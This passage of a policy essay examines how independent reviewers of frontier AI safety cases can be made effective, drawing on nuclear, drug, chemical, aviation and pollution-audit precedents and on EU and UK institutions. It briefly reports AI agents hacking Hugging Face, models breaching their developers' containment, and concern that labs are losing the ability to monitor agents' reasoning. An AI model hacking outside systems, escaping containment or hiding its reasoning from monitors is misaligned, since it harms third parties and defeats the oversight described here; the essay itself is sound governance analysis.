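Checking the advice also matters because advisers make mistakes. The Commission had classified some powdered forms of titanium dioxide, a common white pigment, as a suspected carcinogen on the advice of the same risk committee. The committee relied on a study in which rats developed lung tumours after inhaling the dust. Enough dust of almost any kind can overload a rat's lungs and cause tumours, so the committee had to work out whether this had happened. It calculated this using the density of single particles, but in the lungs the particles form looser clumps, which take up more room.

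In August, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) upheld the annulment of the classification because the committee had failed to take all the relevant factors into account. It also criticised the lower court for exceeding the limits of judicial review, since judges can ask whether the scientists considered how the particles clump but shouldn't choose the correct density themselves.

This judgment concerned a classification, not an authorisation, and went in industry's favour, but the principle is the same as in the other two cases. The court struck down the Commission's decision because the Commission had adopted reasoning with a gap in it, regardless of how many experts had approved that reasoning.

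### Four questions about any adviser

None of these advisers can bind the regulator as the scientific committees do in US fisheries. Their influence depends on the rules around them.

| | Is review compulsory? | Is the advice public? | Must the regulator explain a departure? | Can a court test the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors | Yes for new plants; the NRC can waive some other reviews | Yes, apart from classified material | Staff reply to recommendations in writing | Yes, but judges defer heavily on technical matters |
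| French reactors | The authority does its own assessment | The law requires publication of results | There is no separate institute to depart from | Yes |
| US medicines | No, but the FDA must give reasons for not referring a new drug | Yes, including the votes | It must record the reasons for its decision, but need not answer each point | Companies can challenge refusals; others struggle to challenge approvals |
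| EU chemicals | Yes, for each application | Yes | Yes, under EU case law | Yes, and national governments and the Parliament can sue |

Compulsory review seems to have its greatest effect on whether regulators consult their advisers at all. The ACRS has kept its role in new licensing despite an executive order aimed at shrinking it, because only Congress can remove that duty. The FDA has much more freedom to decide whether to consult its committees, and now seldom does. Compulsory review wastes effort on routine cases, and the best remedy is probably to let the advisers decline to review them, as Bowen and colleagues suggest.

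Publishing advisers' views takes little effort and works even without a court. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission could keep its committee's doubts from a state governor. By 2020 the FDA's committee was voting in public, so the public could see in June 2021 that the agency had approved a drug against the committee's advice. Publication didn't stop the approval, but it probably made doctors and insurers more wary of the drug.

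A duty to give reasons is useful only if the reasons have to address the advice. In a 2002 case that Pfizer brought over antibiotics in animal feed, EU judges ruled that an institution rejecting its scientific committee's opinion must explain why, and that the explanation must be of at least the same scientific quality as the opinion. The FDA explained its approval of aducanumab at length, but because it had switched to a different ground for approval, it could do so without showing that the committee had been wrong about the trials.

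The EU cases also show the value of deciding in advance who may sue. Sweden and the Parliament didn't have to prove that lead paint or chromium had harmed them. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that doctors had no standing to challenge the FDA's regulation of an abortion pill, because the drug's availability hadn't injured them. Under rules like that, a company can contest a refusal but hardly anyone can contest an approval, which gives regulators another reason to approve.

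Courts are slow, however. The final judgment on lead chromates came more than four years after the authorisation, and the one on chromium trioxide took more than two years. An AI developer might have replaced its model several times by then. A judgment could still change how the regulator handles the next application, but the only effective check on the original model would be what the regulator had to publish before its release.

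## What makes a reviewer independent, and how has independent review failed?

Even a regulator that handles advice well can get bad advice, if the reviewer was never in a position to disagree. People often call a reviewer independent because it belongs to a different organisation from the developer. That test is too weak, since a separate organisation may still depend on the developer for money, information or its next invitation. Six more specific questions are more useful, and a regulator can answer most of them before the review starts:

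1. Who appoints the reviewer? A developer that makes the choice can avoid its harshest critics without putting pressure on anyone.
2. Who pays? A reviewer that lives on the developer's fees has to think about the next contract.
3. What may the reviewer see, and who settles a dispute about access?
4. Who controls publication?
5. What happens to the developer's staff if they speak to the reviewer?
6. Does the reviewer have the skill to disagree? If not, it will have to take the developer's word on the hardest points.

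Staff matter to a review because they often know things that no document records. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that employees may tell reviewers about problems they haven't shared with senior managers. It also lists self-censorship among the obstacles to a good review.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot-air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the design had been dangerous for decades and that the aircraft's safety case had been the best chance to discover this.

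BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on that safety case for a project team at the Ministry of Defence. The team used QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as its independent adviser. At a meeting in 2004, BAE presented its work to both as complete. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE had left over 40 per cent of the hazards open and over 30 per cent unclassified, and deliberately didn't disclose the scale of this at the meeting. The project team later had to deal with the open hazards itself, and wrongly classed the fire risk from the duct as "tolerable".

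Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had never clarified its role, sent a poorly briefed representative to the crucial meeting, and signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. He called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant".

On paper, QinetiQ would have done reasonably well on the six questions. It wasn't hired by BAE for this job, it could have asked for the reports, and it employed engineers who could understand them. Its weak point was its client, the project team, which wanted a finished safety case and so had little reason to welcome an adviser who showed that the work was incomplete. Nearly everyone involved also assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, which made the safety case seem like a formality.

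Independence leaves a reviewer free to find fault, but a regulator also needs evidence that the reviewer looked for it. The regulator could require reviewers to list the documents they read, the claims they tested and the questions they asked, with the answers. METR's list of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm was a record of this kind, but QinetiQ could not have produced one.

After the inquiry, Britain created the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator separate from the teams that buy and fly military aircraft. Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to keep people focused on what could go wrong.

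### Boeing employees who checked for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a false reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners but has never had enough engineers to check every part, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. About 1,500 people at Boeing did such checks, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them. The Boeing employees had the skill and access a reviewer needs, but Boeing selected them, paid them and decided on their promotions.

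Expert panels disagreed about how far this arrangement was to blame. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Separate groups of officials had received information about the software in fragments, which made its implications hard to see. The team also reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees doing the FAA's checks. But a committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and that the FAA should keep using it.

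These conclusions can be reconciled. Delegation probably works well for a seat or a tyre, which the regulator has seen many times before, but it works badly for a new and dangerous feature that only the manufacturer understands. The regulator then depends on the manufacturer to point out that the feature is new and dangerous.

In 2016, Boeing surveyed the employees doing this work, and a committee of the US House of Representatives later published results from the survey. Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

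In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each employee who checks on its behalf and to review the assumptions behind critical design features before delegating decisions about them. It also barred manufacturers from interfering with these employees. Another expert panel, set up by the same law, reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the work, which reduced but didn't remove the opportunities for retaliation, particularly when managers set salaries or decided whom to lay off. OpenAI's internal dissenters, who write a report against their own company's safety case, are in much the same position as these Boeing employees.

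### Who pays?

The best evidence on how payment affects a reviewer's independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories must hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 of these factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the usual system, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor, the auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent.

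For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and arranged for others to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants responded by polluting less. The experiment shows that auditors with the same training can report very different results when their incentives change, but it changed several conditions together, so it doesn't show how much payment alone mattered.

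METR, which relies on donations, avoids this conflict by refusing developers' money. According to its report *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating how the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, in line with its standard policy. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that is assessing OpenAI's alignment tests, isn't taking payment either, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide equipment and workspace.

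Reviewers can depend on a developer for more than money, as the Hugging Face investigation showed. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who had earlier warned about the effects of safety cases on people's thinking, worked at OpenAI's offices. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that their work there was planned for two days but took six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the data. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them and stood by their findings. They also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

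METR doesn't need OpenAI's money, but it still has a conflict of interest because it needs OpenAI's permission to do this work. Donations can't remove that conflict, so a legal right of access would help more than additional funding.

The investigators also lacked time, which can limit even a reviewer with the skill to disagree. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

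Donations are also an unreliable way to fund reviews of an industry this large. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that developers pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05 per cent of what they invest in general-purpose AI. They estimate that this would be about $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period.

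A fund would not remove every financial tie. Koivula and Tlaie note that many people with the right skills have worked for AI companies and still hold shares they can't yet sell, or may hope to work for one later. Developers may also try to buy their reviewers. According to a report in *The Information* cited by thezvi, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of the four assessors it announced in November, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Declining is a good sign, but a developer that can offer to buy its reviewer has a great deal of influence over it.

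### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that trade secrets would leak.

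The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract of a kind already in use, which can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

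Companies reasonably fear that embedded evaluators could carry what they learn to a rival. The companies discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Both precautions would weaken the review. Staff are less likely to speak freely in front of a colleague who is there to observe. Only a handful of groups can do this work, so the ban would leave some developers without an experienced reviewer and make it harder to compare developers.

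By mid-October Anthropic had agreed to much better terms for METR, which can even dispute redactions in public without revealing what they hide, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators start with less. OpenAI's agreements, announced a month later, are narrower. The terms for four reviewers show how much "independent evaluation" can vary:

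| Reviewer and developer | What the reviewer may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, without approval but with narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a review of one chapter of the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves, for now |
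| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | A report on released models only, subject to redactions |

OpenAI can't demand that Apollo remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This restriction is partly justified, because one engineer's memory may be wrong. But OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, and that makes the restriction more worrying.

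Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would want to know about exactly those models. The OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will receive the unredacted report and can hear Transluce's complaints about access. That is better than leaving such complaints to the managers under review, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

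All these agreements give reviewers the valuable right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can then discount a finding that rests on partial evidence, although they still can't tell what the missing evidence would have shown.

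ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says assessors will get some of the same resources as its own researchers. No law required OpenAI to offer the agreements. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access, and Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, according to thezvi.

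Even with better terms, reviewers wouldn't be certain of their findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance according to how much auditors have to take on trust, and places the best current practice at the lowest level. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

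### Staff who talk to reviewers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, wrote that she was dismissed over her access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove.

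OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". But he believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

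Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may have legal reasons for not giving details in public. Still, whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could affect later reviews, because employees who don't know what these three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones, though this is only his account.

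The most practical remedy is one the researchers requested in their letter, that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. A regulator could go further and require private interviews with staff the reviewer chooses, written reasons for dismissing anyone who took part in a review, and an appeal to someone outside the company. The Boeing panel's findings suggest that even these measures would leave some room for less obvious punishments, such as a poor pay rise.

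### Private verifiers with a government licence

Several scholars and policymakers want the government to license private organisations to check whether developers meet public safety goals. Gillian Hadfield has developed this idea for years under the name "regulatory markets", and the nonprofit Fathom has turned a version of it into model legislation. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, supporters distrust fixed rules for the same reasons advocates of safety cases do. They also argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency and that competition among verifiers should improve their methods.

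The supporters are right that governments don't have enough expertise, and Fathom's version offers developers some protection from lawsuits in return for taking part. But in most versions the developer would choose and pay its verifier, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares AI verifiers to credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency refused to give a package the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient one. The agencies had government approval, but any penalty for bad ratings was years away and too small to threaten their survival, whereas a strict agency would have lost customers immediately. Scholl expects AI verifiers to compete in the same way, offering speed and low prices while doing only the minimum that the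 government's standards require.

The government's threat to withdraw a lax verifier's licence is credible only if someone notices the laxity before a disaster and the government is willing to shrink the market. Scholl points out that officials have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of just $745,000.

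A stronger answer is to stop developers from choosing their reviewers. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors but want standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient one. They also want waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a public-interest body to audit the auditors. Some co-authors work for organisations that would do such audits or promote them, including Fathom, so they have a stake in the proposal too.

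Assigning verifiers at random would go further. Scholl objects that this destroys the competition that was supposed to drive innovation. It would end competition for clients, but verifiers could still compete for a place in the pool and for bonuses based on accuracy, as the Gujarat auditors did. Accuracy would be harder to measure, because nobody can check an estimate of catastrophic risk against a true value the way a second inspector can measure the same chimney. A regulator could at least have a second team repeat part of a review and compare the results.

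The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer has to pay if it underestimates the risk, so it has a reason to choose a demanding reviewer. This approach has worked before. Koivula and Tlaie describe how, after an explosion at a brewery in 1865, German entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. That association was the beginning of the TÜV inspection organisations.

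Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn from experience, and one explosion could not ruin them all. AI catastrophes might be too rare to learn from, and a single one might ruin every insurer. An insurer's losses also stop at the policy limit, much as a developer's stop at bankruptcy. If a policy pays up to $10 billion and a failure would cost society $1,000 billion, even a perfectly informed insurer has reason to spend only a hundredth of what preventing the failure is worth to society. Insurance looks promising for outages and ordinary accidents, but someone other than the insurer must decide how much checking is enough for the largest risks.

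### When should a public body do the work itself?

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared auditing in nine industries, including aviation, telecommunications and finance. Public bodies were more involved where the information was sensitive, checking a company's claims was expensive, the risks were uncertain, and failures could badly harm outsiders. They were also more involved where a few companies dominated the market. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies supervise the auditors.

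Safety cases for frontier AI meet all these conditions. Their evidence can include commercial secrets and details useful for weapons. METR's deepest review took about eleven weeks, and only a handful of developers produce the most capable models. Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings. They would have private firms, under public supervision, do most of the audits of security and company governance and most of the tests that only use a model from outside. They estimate that the public body might need hundreds of employees in a large jurisdiction.

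Their study describes industry practices but doesn't measure how well they work. It classes aviation as a field where public bodies are heavily involved at every step. That matches the FAA's legal responsibilities, but the FAA was much less involved in checking MCAS. A public body that has a duty to review but too few engineers will delegate the work, probably to the developer. If a government can't recruit enough specialists, it would do better to hire outside reviewers itself and keep a few staff skilled enough to challenge them.

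### Independence from governments

Public bodies have interests of their own. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted reactors built, and a government that hopes for investment from AI companies may want models released. A scientific body that governments create therefore has to show that it is independent of governments as well as industry.

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the United Nations' new panel of 40 experts has not done this. Member states appoint the panel from the Secretary-General's shortlist, and its staff belong to a UN office with its own policy role. The panel's report names its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It doesn't give the amounts or any conditions, or include declarations of the members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress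 that this isn't evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

They also criticise the panel for relying heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them when it makes claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems. They add that the panel's report presents a broad consensus and notes only that "no member endorses every point", so a reader can't tell which points its members dispute.

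This report was preliminary, and some of the missing information may exist but be unpublished. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so her criticism is unlikely to come from hostility to the idea. Most of what the critics ask for is also routine elsewhere. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a standing committee that reviews such declarations in confidence.

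Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its methods, its members' interests and their disagreements, and to have a standing committee that can bar members from topics on which they have a conflict of interest. They also want the panel to publish records of its deliberations. This is their most debatable request, because scientists may be less willing to change their minds if every early opinion goes on record. Publishing only the final disagreements, with reasons, would give readers most of the benefit.

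Their remaining proposals are to pool the panel's funding, so that no government's money pays for a particular report, and to separate its scientific work from the UN office that staffs it. The panel can't make these changes itself, because they depend on the member states and the UN Secretariat.

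## Which bodies could review AI safety cases today, and what force would their advice have?

No scientific body in the European Union, Britain or the United States has a legal duty to review a frontier developer's safety case before the developer releases its model. The EU comes closest, with a panel of 60 independent experts who can warn regulators about a dangerous model. Britain has well-funded government testers but no law that makes developers cooperate with them. American states mostly require developers to publish information, while the White House has asked companies to accept outside auditors.

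### The safety case that goes to Brussels

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

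A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report. The report must explain in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The company must also explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

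A document like this is effectively a safety case, but the company chooses its own objective. Under the code, each signatory defines and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the developer makes the largest value judgement in the document unless the AI Office objects. The Commission has a separate ethics adviser, the Ethics Advice Mechanism, which published its latest advice on AI, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, in November 2026. But the code doesn't require anyone to consult the Mechanism about a particular company's criteria.

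The AI Office doesn't license models either. A developer can release its model once it has sent in its report. The AI Office can then ask questions, run its own evaluation, or require the company to restrict or withdraw the model.

### What the code asks of outside evaluators

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions. A signatory can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip outside testing if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the model for further testing.

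These evaluators only run tests. The code doesn't ask anyone outside the company to read the justification and say whether the tests support it. It does require companies to assign four internal responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Whoever is responsible for assurance could examine the justification, but that person may well be an employee, like OpenAI's internal dissenters.

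The AI Office is trying to raise the standard of outside testing. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the field they are testing, have the necessary evaluation skills and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence, and the AI Office says its views may still change.

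A public score would make it harder for a developer to pick a weak or friendly tester. But a team could score highly without any experience of reviewing a safety case.

### Who sits on the EU's scientific panel?

The AI Act also created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office and national authorities. The Commission appointed its 60 members to two-year terms on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

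The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. Members may not work for an AI developer, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests, including relevant circumstances of close family, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. Under the AI Act's text, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 68*, members may "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone".

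The rule on contracts leaves room for judgement. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Marius Hobbhahn as a member. He co-founded Apollo Research, which agreed in November to assess some of OpenAI's safety claims. Few people can judge a safety case without having worked with a developer, so excluding everyone in his position would deprive the panel of much of its expertise. The regulation offers a narrower remedy, because the Commission considers conflicts of interest again each time it assigns a task and could give OpenAI's documents to other members. It must also take members off a task if their evaluation work for the Commission could affect their impartiality.

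Some people worried more about the national quotas. The regulation calls for one to three experts from each EU country and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and people from these countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that every small country had a suitable expert in such a young field. Zenner wanted the Commission to use its right to depart from the quotas to recruit outside evaluators who had tested frontier models. The final list includes members from Malta, Cyprus and Luxembourg, but it also includes several experienced outside evaluators and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, so the quotas don't seem to have kept out the people Zenner wanted.

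The panel is less independent of the Commission than of developers. The Commission appoints the members and, on their recommendation, the chair. Commission staff run the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission pays members who lead or contribute to tasks the AI Office has requested. The regulation provides no fee for work that members start themselves, including warning the AI Office about a risk it hasn't asked about.

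### From a doubt to a "qualified alert"

The panel's formal warning is called a qualified alert. The panel may issue one if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. That is a low standard of proof, and public evidence may be enough to meet it. If the panel wants to see a developer's confidential safety documents first, the route is long:

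1. The Commission makes one member the rapporteur, who leads the task, and may add two contributors.
2. At least a third of the panel, or 20 of the 60 members, authorises the rapporteur to ask for the documents.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking account of trade secrets.
4. If it agrees, the Commission can send the developer a request for the documents.
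5. The rapporteur and contributors read them through a secure system for a limited time.
6. At least 31 of the 60 members vote to issue an alert.
7. The AI Office has another two weeks to decide whether to act.

The AI Office can extend both of its deadlines by asking for more information. Even without extensions, its two decisions could take four weeks, and the developer and the readers also need time. The panel doesn't automatically receive the Model Report, so it would probably be reviewing a model already on the market.

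Steps 5 and 6 also work poorly together. Only three members may read the confidential documents, so at least 28 of the 31 who must vote for an alert would rely on their colleagues' accounts. Restricting access protects trade secrets, but a developer could reasonably complain about an alert backed mostly by people who hadn't seen the evidence, and a cautious member might refuse to vote for one. Letting a larger group read the documents under the same confidentiality rules would help.

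The Commission has few obligations once it receives an alert. The European Commission's *Article 90* states that it "may" exercise its powers. The AI Office must evaluate the alert and decide within two weeks whether to use those powers. If it decides to use them, it must first inform a board of national representatives, and the secretariat must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise it. If it decides to do nothing, it closes the alert.

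The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents, but not when it closes an alert. It would make more sense to require reasons only for closing an alert, or for both, because dismissing a warning from most of the panel matters far more than withholding a document. The dispute over antibiotics in animal feed established that EU judges expect an institution to explain why it rejects its scientists' opinion. No court has yet had to decide whether that duty covers a closed alert.

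It is also unclear whether the public would hear about an alert. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". The rule doesn't explicitly cover alerts, and the last exception is broad.

### What the panel has done so far

The European Commission has not reported any qualified alert from the scientific panel. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission's account of the 23 November 2026 meeting, doesn't mention one. The panel could have issued an alert confidentially, but at that meeting it was still working out the scope of its first projects, which cover evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

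The panel has had some influence without issuing an alert. On 9 October it held a special meeting about models escaping their developers' control, then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to report every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and describe what they had changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. These are good questions for a reviewer to ask, because the answers could show whether an argument based on containment still holds.

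The AI Office sent its first requests on 29 August, before the panel became involved. Mondaq reports that some of them asked about outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients. Such requests are legally binding, and a developer that gives false or misleading answers risks a fine. A reviewer with access to those answers would have a great advantage over METR or Apollo, which rely on companies' voluntary cooperation. The panel hasn't yet used this advantage to publish a review of a developer's safety argument.

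### Britain's testers and its missing regulator

A developer has no legal duty to send its safety case to anyone in the British government. The AI Security Institute (AISI) examines frontier models by agreement with the companies, sometimes before release. An opinion article, Mint's *AI oversight*, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and says it has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AISI had early access to Mythos, the Anthropic model with unusual hacking capabilities. Its researchers have also sketched possible safety cases, so they are better prepared than most officials to review a real one.

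AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, and a developer can refuse them access or release a model regardless of what they find. Ministers have discussed changing this. In January 2025 the government agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation and promised to consult "shortly" on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said only that the government would consider compulsory testing before release if it seemed useful, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

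In November 2026 a House of Commons committee on business and science proposed a much firmer arrangement in *Guardrails for Growth*. It called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, summarises how the committee would divide the work:

- Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would determine what risks society should accept.
- AISI would supply technical evidence to inform those decisions.
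- A new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the requirements. It could demand independent verification of safety claims, pause dangerous training, and delay or forbid a release.

Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. They would have to reassess a system if its capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially.

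Developers had promised the committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models. The committee found that each company uses its own safety thresholds and judges for itself whether it has met them. Among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, it listed the lack of any official definition of unacceptable harm. DeepMind's safety case also lacked such a definition, saying that society should decide which harms are severe. Under the committee's plan, ministers would have to provide the definition.

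The plan resembles American fisheries law, where a council chooses how much risk to accept and scientists work out what that choice allows, but it is less complete. By SCL's account, the committee would give the regulator power to require verification. This doesn't settle whether AISI or a private firm would do it, or whether the regulator must answer the reviewer's findings or could lawfully ignore them. AISI also sits inside a government department, so its scientists would be advising ministers who can set their budget, which is uncomfortably close to the Canadian arrangement for fisheries.

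Parliamentary convention gives the government two months to reply to a select committee, so its formal answer may not come until January 2027. The nearest thing to an official position comes from the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He told MPs that independent experts should be allowed to assess how well companies manage the risks of AI, and offered AISI's help in evaluating models, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He presented independent assessment as one of four safeguards for countries to agree at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. An international agreement in late 2027 is a slower and less certain route to such assessment than a British law.

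### Should AISI become the regulator?

Parliament could instead give AISI the power to stop a release, without building a second body and finding scarce technical staff for it. AISI would no longer depend on invitations, and developers could not ignore its scientists' findings. A new regulator without its own specialists would probably accept AISI's view on difficult questions anyway, so the two bodies would be separate only formally.

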